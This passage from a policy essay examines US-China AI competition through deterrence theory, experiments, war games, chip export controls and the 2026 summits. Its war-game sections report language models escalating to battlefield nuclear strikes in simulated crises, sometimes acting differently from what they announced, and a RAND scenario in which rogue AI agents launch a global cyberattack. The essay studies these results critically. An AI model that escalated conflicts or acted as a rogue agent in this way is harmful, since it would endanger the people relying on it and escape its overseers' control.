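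The strategy of restraint also depends on a threat. In the model by Patell and Guest, the United States makes its promise because China could start a costly war. If China could not, an aggressive American government would have no reason to promise anything. But China would lose most of that ability once the United States had a decisive strategic advantage. If Washington still kept its promise, the peace would no longer depend on a Chinese threat, which would be strong evidence against the claim that peace always needs a threat. But China would be taking an enormous risk by relying on that promise.

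These proposals give some support to the narrower claim that rivals with a reason to cheat usually need a penalty to keep them from cheating. They offer little evidence about states that have no such reason. Coe and Vaynman set aside cases in which a state would not arm even without an agreement, and peace is most likely to last without threats in those cases.

They also do not support the idea that superiority keeps the peace. An agreement that depends on penalties lasts only while each side can impose them on the other, and a decisive lead in AI could take that ability away from the weaker side.

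## Experiments and war games

Governments choose when to make threats, and they often threaten rivals who were already dangerous, so the effect of the threat itself is seldom clear from history. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning threats and power shifts to people in a laboratory or a survey. But the participants stand to lose at most a few dollars, far less than governments risk in a war.

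### Bargaining for money

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested the commitment problem by having people repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. The model predicts that when strength is shifting, players lose more to failed bargains the more likely they are to meet again. Most earlier work had instead stressed the benefits of repetition, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

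An invented example shows why. Two players divide 100 in each round. Either can fight once. Each then loses 20, and the winner takes everything from then on. The stronger player has a 60% chance of winning now, but only 30% from the next round onwards.

| Chance of each further round | Expected value of all rounds | Fighting now, for the declining player | Best deal the other can credibly offer |
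| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 140 |
| 75% | 400 | 220 | 205 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 580 | 388 |

The rising player can hand over all of the first 100 but can't promise to stay generous later. That first payment is enough if the game will probably end soon. But if the game will probably last ten rounds, one round's prize can't make up for the nine rounds in which the declining player will be weak.

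Tingley's participants broadly behaved as predicted. Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas got a similar result in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2014), where people chose conflict more often when the future mattered more. So a long future helps rivals restrain each other while the balance of power between them is stable, but can push them towards war when that balance is about to change. If rivals expect a lead in AI to be permanent, the side about to fall behind would have the most to gain by fighting early.

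In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some participants to conditions that create a commitment problem, to estimate its effect on bargaining. Kai Quek also studied the standard explanations for war in the laboratory, in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017). Random assignment removes the doubt about hidden hostility that weakens the arms-race statistics, because hostility between participants can't influence which conditions they are assigned.

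In experimental contests, however, people tend to fight harder than the theory predicts, and they also often keep to settlements that nothing enforces. The first habit makes conflict worse and the second makes it less likely, and it is hard to know which of them a cabinet would share. The experiments support the claim that shifting power and unenforceable promises can cause conflict between people who have no other quarrel, but they can't show how much of the conflict between real states has this cause.

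### Asking people about threats

Survey experiments give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same imaginary crisis and compare their answers. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon gave one to members of Israel's parliament, some of whom had real experience of such decisions. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), they reported that public threats and troop mobilisations both made a country look more determined, as Fearon's theory predicts. But the politicians differed a good deal in how far they believed the signals, so the same threat may convince one leader but not another. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did.

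In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz had already tested why a public threat might be believable. He told Americans about a president who either stayed out of a foreign conflict or threatened to intervene and then backed down. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who backed down. A president might well accept that penalty to avoid a nuclear war.

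A credible threat may still make the target more determined to resist. Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang found strong evidence of this effect in their survey experiments for *Coercion and Provocation* (2021). They think the reason is concern for reputation and honour, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the deterrence formula, the humiliation of giving in would lower the value of doing nothing, so a threat would have to be more credible to work.

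Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek ran parallel surveys in China and the United States for *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). Both publics reasoned in ways that fit the security dilemma. Encouraging people to see things from the other side, a popular remedy for mistrust, could backfire when they already felt threatened. Someone who imagines how a frightened rival thinks may conclude that the rival is about to attack.

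These surveys measure opinions about imaginary events, and most respondents will never take part in a decision about war. With the partial exception of the study in Israel, the surveys are better evidence about the political pressure on leaders than about what leaders would do.

### War games about AI

In war games, people play the role of governments and argue about what to do. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about whether a country might attack its rival's AI industry to stay ahead in the race to AGI or to stop the rival from getting there first. The attack could range from hacking to military force. The game's designers want to know when competitors resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more stable.

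Breakwater puts human players in the situation that MAIM and the theory of preventive attack describe. The effect of beliefs may be the most useful thing to study, since Burdette and Demelash's argument depends heavily on what leaders expect AGI to do. But the game is new, and RAND presents what it has learned as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

An older series of RAND exercises has produced more results. In each two-hour session, participants play senior American officials who must advise the president on how to respond to an AI crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions about a Chinese push for AGI. Players wanted a more aggressive response if they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage.

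This fits the theory of preventive war, and it suggests that the argument over a decisive strategic advantage could affect policy long before anyone knows who is right. But the players' beliefs weren't randomly assigned, and someone who already favours confronting China may also be more likely to believe that coming second would be a catastrophe. Because everyone plays an American official, the sessions also can't show whether Chinese leaders would give way to the players' chosen response.

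Two other scenarios in the series involve attacks that are hard to attribute. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on seven "societal warfare" games, China stirs up American anger about AI and job losses, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. They also thought conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate. In four sessions of a "robot insurgency" scenario, players faced a global cyberattack of unknown origin that turned out to be the work of rogue AI agents. There too, RAND found the international response depended on identifying the attacker.

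Both scenarios are a problem for deterrence by punishment. A threat to retaliate deters less if the attacker expects the victim to spend weeks working out who attacked, and it is useless against software that no government sent. If the victim guesses wrong, it may start a war with a country that did nothing. Deterrence by denial suffers less from this problem, because a well-protected data centre resists an attack whoever is behind it.

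A longer game, *Intelligence Rising*, takes four to five hours and includes companies as well as governments. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically represent governments such as China and the United States and developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

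That experienced people made that choice so early is interesting, but the higher odds of an invasion came from the moderator, not from anything a Chinese leader did. Any war game needs rules about how the world responds, and those rules reflect the designers' theory of war. A game like this can show players a danger they had overlooked, but it can't confirm that the danger is real.

The players' own choices are more informative, especially when many groups face the same problem under different conditions. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports on a game in which 580 players faced a crisis between nuclear powers. The researchers varied whether each side had a cyber weapon that could disable its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Players who feared that their own system was vulnerable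 did not rush to use nuclear weapons, although many theorists would have expected them to. Players who were confident in their cyber weapon were the bigger danger, because they were more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerability also led some players to delegate launch authority or automate it.

This is some of the best experimental evidence against the idea that superiority makes peace safer, although it concerns one special kind of superiority. An AI that seemed able to disarm a rival might have the same effect on the government that owned it, even if Fearon is right that it would fail to do so.

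An earlier RAND war game, published in 2020, dealt with AI and autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Players showed resolve by setting their systems to act more independently. This resembles burning the bridge behind an army, since a commander who has handed a decision to a machine can no longer hesitate. The speed of these systems then led to unintended escalation. Brundage had no example of a flash war, and this game provides a simulated one, but a single game can show only that a flash war is conceivable. RAND also concluded that forces with people aboard may deter better than unmanned ones, which fits Schelling's view of the garrison in West Berlin.

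### Language models playing states

Language models can play hundreds of turns without a break, so they are a cheap substitute for human players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, published in 2024 by Juan-Pablo Rivera and his co-authors, was one of the first careful tests. Copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In a policy brief for Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, they said that the models escalated in hard-to-predict ways. Some started arms races, and in rare cases a model launched a nuclear weapon. The most violent model had not received the training that companies use to make models safe for the public.

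Max Lamparth and his colleagues made a more useful comparison the same year in *Human vs. Machine*. They had teams made up of 214 national security experts respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same teams. There was considerable agreement between people and models, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the simulated experts agreed far too easily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that it was not really simulating people.

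Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a study he released in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pairing and one for each model against itself. On every turn, a model predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

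Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games and threatened a nuclear attack on the rival's homeland in 16. All-out nuclear war was rare. The article notes that the study had not been peer reviewed.

Threats seldom made an opponent yield and more often provoked counter-escalation. After one model used battlefield nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated no more than about a quarter of the time. Conflicts escalated faster when both players had shown that they were credible. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence.

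Every game began in a crisis, so Payne could not observe a threat that prevented one. Fearon's point about selection therefore applies, which weakens these results as evidence against the idea that credible threats keep the peace. GPT-5.2 was also cautious in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so the results partly reflect the time limits.

Human players have behaved very differently. Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 Cold War games played mostly by American officials and military officers for *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against an enemy that had none. The gap between his results and Payne's makes it unwise to treat the 95% rate of nuclear use as a forecast, but it does not measure the difference between people and machines, because the scenarios also differed.

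Language models do not always escalate in war games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a long border dispute, expecting the kind of escalation that Rivera and Payne had found. In the first game, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side had new battlefield nuclear weapons and a slight advantage, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players set their own goals in both games. Two games are weak evidence, since both would end peacefully a quarter of the time even if each had an even chance of ending in war. Still, they are a reason to suspect that goals, deadlines and other rules cause much of the escalation in such simulations, though League and Dawson think its source is still unknown.

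The models' behavior matters most where governments might use them for advice in a real crisis, because a tendency to escalate would be dangerous there whatever its cause. It is much weaker evidence of how governments behave. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, but unlike a government's leaders, they don't risk losing cities and have no generals who might overrule them.

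CSIS's *Red Kraken* is more optimistic. After a tabletop exercise on cyberattacks, it concluded that a trained AI agent mimicked Beijing effectively, and suggested building others to mimic Tehran, Moscow and Pyongyang. Such an agent may well give American players a harder and less predictable opponent, but a convincing performance doesn't show that it would choose what Chinese leaders would choose. Lamparth and his colleagues could check their models against human experts, but nobody has been able to run the same scenario with the people who would make the decisions in Beijing.

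## What the United States and China have said and done, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began restricting the chips that China can buy for AI, mainly to stay ahead. Beijing's decision-makers, who don't take part in the war games, have been responding to real American pressure since then. The two governments' actions over this period are the closest thing there is to a field test of the theories. The test is imperfect because Washington changed its policy several times and neither side has published its leaders' private reasons.

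### What American leaders believe

Senior Biden administration officials came to think that the first country to reach AGI might gain a lasting advantage, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article that criticizes that belief. Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him alongside senators from both parties who talked about beating China, so the aim did not depend on who was president.

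Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its claim that an American and allied victory is "imperative". But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, said victory would mean that the world ran on American technology instead of Chinese.

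This difference matters a great deal for chip policy. If the race ends when someone builds AGI, selling advanced chips to China helps it win, but if the race is for customers, refusing to sell gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. In his January 2026 military strategy, Hegseth sought a third kind of dominance, on the battlefield.

People who have run security policy sound less certain than these documents. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, interviewed senior national security leaders for OpenAI and found nobody who was confident that they could predict AI's effects or that they knew the best policy. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought AI's effect on the armed forces would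 depend mostly on how well they absorbed it. If he is right, a lead of a few months in the best models may be worth little in a war. But Pat Fitch, a deputy director at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, thought it was most important to get there first, so that the country could quickly turn AI into real advances.

Pruet and his co-authors agree with the RAND study of preventive attack that a country that is behind has more reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive suddenly. For example, they imagine AI making research on submarine detection ten times faster from 2030. A century's worth of progress would then take ten years, and would be complete before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. OpenAI chose the people it interviewed and sells the technology they discussed, so the interviews show a range of opinion but not how common each view is.

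The American public seems less eager for fast AI development than its leaders. In a Gallup poll published in September 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible.

### What Chinese leaders say they want

Chinese leaders have also talked about winning. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's primary leader in AI by 2030 and to "firmly seize the strategic initiative", as *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies.

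More recent Chinese plans concentrate on the economy. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national strategy, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. On AGI, the March 2026 five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which took decades to change the balance of power.

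In July 2025, three days after Trump released his plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Beijing offered to host in Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). This fits Beijing's stated aim of making AI available to everyone, but it is also a good way to win customers and diplomatic support. The Trump administration hopes to do much the same by exporting American technology.

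### Whether there is a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks people associated with the United States constructed the story that China is racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes a similar case.

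The best evidence for this view is that Transformer found no concerted effort to concentrate China's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Chinese developers also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese companies, had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines instead. However, the Transformer article draws on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it does not independently confirm his view.

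The historian Niall Ferguson takes the opposite position in a 2026 working paper for the Hoover Institution. He describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and the other between the superpowers. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China may be staying out of the race partly because American controls have made it so hard to enter, an explanation that would please supporters of those controls. Kwan Yee Ng, who works for an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories with few advanced chips and little capital.

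Much of this dispute is about what "race" means. The two countries clearly compete for customers, influence and military uses of AI. It is much less clear that China is trying to build superintelligence first, and this is the belief that could lead an American government to neglect safety or attack a Chinese project.

The United States began the Manhattan Project to beat Germany to an atomic bomb, but Germany was never close to completing one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government could take dangerous risks because it wrongly believed a rival was close, and cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated China's progress in AI. Some of those observers had an interest in overstating it. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI version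 of the Manhattan Project, and one official later concluded that this claim was a sales pitch.

Rendall and colleagues think a false belief in a race could become true, because China may feel compelled to race if the belief takes hold. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is a single second-hand remark, but it is consistent with the security dilemma.

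### Chip controls and China's responses

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The next month the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of AI had by then become a policy of slowing China down.

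| Date | United States and allies | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Washington restricts AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Complains to the World Trade Organization |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict equipment; Washington closes gaps in its chip rules | Bars the American chipmaker Micron from critical infrastructure; requires export licences for gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Washington restricts the fast memory that AI chips need | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
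| April–August 2025 | Washington blocks Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows it again | Discourages its companies from buying the H20 |
| September–November 2025 | Washington extends its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, then suspends the extension | Announces broad controls on rare earths, then suspends them |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 | Continues to promote its own chips |
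| November 2026 | Washington restricts remote access to advanced chips | Objects |

The original controls were closer to denial than to a threat in the usual sense, because they tried to make catching up harder whatever Chinese leaders decided. Washington did not offer to lift them in return for a change in Chinese policy. Officials did offer an assurance that they were building a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, and did not want to hold back China's whole economy. But Washington widened the controls in 2023 and again in 2024, which made the assurance harder to believe.

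### The part played by allies and Taiwan

American export controls would have achieved much less without allies, since Dutch and Japanese companies make a large part of the world's chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. The Dutch government had kept those machines from China since 2019, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some less advanced ones. Japan restricted exports of 23 types of equipment that July.

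Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. The United States can restrict what TSMC sells to Chinese customers because the company depends on American tools and software. Taiwan's government put the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025.

These restrictions may make an attack on Taiwan slightly more attractive to China. An invasion would cut China off from Taiwan's chips, but China has less to lose if it already can't buy the best ones, and wrecked factories would then hurt the United States more than China. In the deterrence formula, the controls reduce the value of the status quo to Beijing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. This is still only a prediction, and China's claim to Taiwan long predates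 AI chips.

### Loosening the controls, and a Chinese threat that worked

US policy became less consistent in 2025. In April the administration required licences to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. The requirement left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). By August the administration was allowing sales again in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump agreed to sales of the H200 for a 25% share. These deals suggest that the administration did not believe advanced chips would decide which country dominated the world.

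China made perhaps the most successful threat of these four years. In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons, and Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. Within weeks Trump and Xi met, and each side suspended its new controls for a year. They later extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. Each country could seriously harm the other and both backed down, which is much closer to deterrence between equals than to a leader dictating terms.

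### What the controls achieved

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* reports that the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese AI companies, but it is hard to say how much they have slowed Chinese AI. Companies adapted by using chips that complied with the rules, designing models that needed less computing power and improving their software. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a supporter of the controls cited his statement in a debate to argue that the controls were working.

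Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. They could have done both. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a tenth of its American rival's computing power, and the shortage drives it to become twice as efficient. It can now do a fifth as much as its rival. But if it publishes its methods, as DeepSeek largely did, the American laboratory can become twice as efficient too, and the Chinese laboratory would again do only a tenth as much.

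DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials in January 2025, but it may not be strong evidence either way. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a later analysis suggesting that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends, and notes that the company's reported training cost is disputed.

### How wide the gap is

Estimates of the American lead vary widely because they measure different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, puts China ahead in computing capacity, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025). Epoch AI, an American research group, and Stanford University's AI Index put the United States well ahead on other measures.

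| Measure | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity (CAICT) | 31% | 39% |
| Share of computing power in known large AI clusters, early 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 75% | About 15% |
| Private investment in AI during 2024 (AI Index) | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Best published models, as of January 2026 (Epoch AI) | In front | About seven months behind on average since 2023 |

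The two estimates of computing power probably differ because of what they include. A national total can include many weaker chips in small data centres, while Epoch counts only large, known clusters. Its data cover a small part of the world's total, and Chinese companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their clusters. If one country has four million chips and another has one million that are each eight times as powerful, the first has half as much computing power. It may be even further behind in training a large model, which requires linking many powerful chips together.

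The other measures have gaps too. Figures for private investment leave out Chinese state money. Comparisons of published models can miss systems that companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. China files about six times as many generative AI patents as the United States, but that count reflects the volume of its research more than the quality.

Pruet and colleagues suggest measures that would be more useful to governments. One is how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain. Another is how quickly its government could redirect computing power to national purposes in an emergency. A country with more computers could still be slower to use them in a crisis.

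Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks this complicates any talks. This situation is also close to the most dangerous one in Roussel et al.'s model, where a small lead gave both sides a reason to race.

### The summits of 2026

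American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI under Biden. They met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Both governments said afterwards that they wanted a constructive relationship of strategic stability, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it. Washington's account emphasized deals rather than the doctrine Beijing was promoting. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

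By July officials were planning to hold these talks in September, before Xi's return visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators were now mainly responsible for coordinating AI issues and would probably concentrate on practical matters such as export controls. Giving them this role made it easier to trade chips for something else, an exchange the Biden administration had avoided.

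On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "by" November. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would occur "in" November. Both also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The American fact sheet, much of which appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also credited the United States' forward military presence with keeping the Indo-Pacific free and open since the Second World War, so the White House evidently saw no conflict between reassuring China and praising the American forces near it.

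Neither Trump nor Xi offered to limit AI. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi asked that the two countries manage their rivalry and keep AI under human control.

The incident channel also needs much work before it can function. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

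In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was established and the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, making it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power they couldn't buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

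Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from approving each target to switching on a machine. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. It says Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control.

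It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one. China's Commerce Ministry did announce that a new trade board set up by the two leaders had held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials may have discussed AI without announcing it, or met later in the month. Either way, the two governments seem to find it easier to set up talks on trade than on AI.

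Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Even if he is right, Beijing has to plan for his successor.

### What each theory predicted

If a lead brings restraint or bargaining, China should have offered concessions as the controls began to hurt. If pressure leads to escalation, each round of controls should have produced retaliation and a bigger Chinese effort, followed by more controls. Rhodium Group thinks such a "snowball effect" has already begun. Supporters of each theory usually understate how well the main events fit the other.

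| What happened | If a lead brings restraint or bargaining | If pressure feeds a spiral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China restricted exports of minerals | It was improving its position before making a deal | It was retaliating, as expected |
| China worked to make its own chips | The controls were hurting | It was responding to a threat |
| China did not visibly race to superintelligence | The controls made the race look hopeless | Hard to explain, unless the pressure was too weak |
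| Both sides suspended new controls in 2025 | They bargained, but under pressure from both sides | The spiral stopped once its cost became obvious |
| They agreed to talk about AI in 2026 | Pressure brought China to the table | Hard to explain, though the talks limit nothing |

China's effort to make its own chips began before the US export controls, so it is weaker evidence of a spiral than it may seem. The State Council's 2017 plan already named a lack of high-end chips as a reason China was behind in AI, and the industry ministry made developing them a priority soon afterwards. The controls probably made this effort more urgent.

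Americans who favour pressure can say that China agreed to talks because it was behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. The timing does not show which explanation is right, because the two governments talked in 2024 while Washington was tightening its controls and again in 2026 after it had loosened them. Both governments may also have wanted to avoid mistaking an accident like the Hugging Face hack for an attack.

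An event that both theories allow for is weak evidence for either one. Suppose someone thinks the two are equally likely to be right, and that talks by 2026 had a 60% chance of happening if a lead brings bargaining and a 50% chance if pressure leads to a spiral. The talks should raise her confidence in the first theory from 50% to only about 55%.

Four years of events between two countries cannot establish cause and effect. Nobody can observe how China would have behaved without the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after they began, and Chinese companies would have spent more on AI after that whatever the United States did. Chip factories also take years to build, so the controls' largest effects, good or bad for the United States, may not have appeared yet. The United States also never tested a consistent policy of staying as far ahead as possible, because it tightened the controls,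 sold exemptions from them and then tightened them again.

Chinese records of the decisions made after October 2022 would help more than further public statements. They could show whether officials asked for more money because the controls frightened them or because they already wanted it, and whether anyone proposed a race to superintelligence and was turned down because China lacked the chips.
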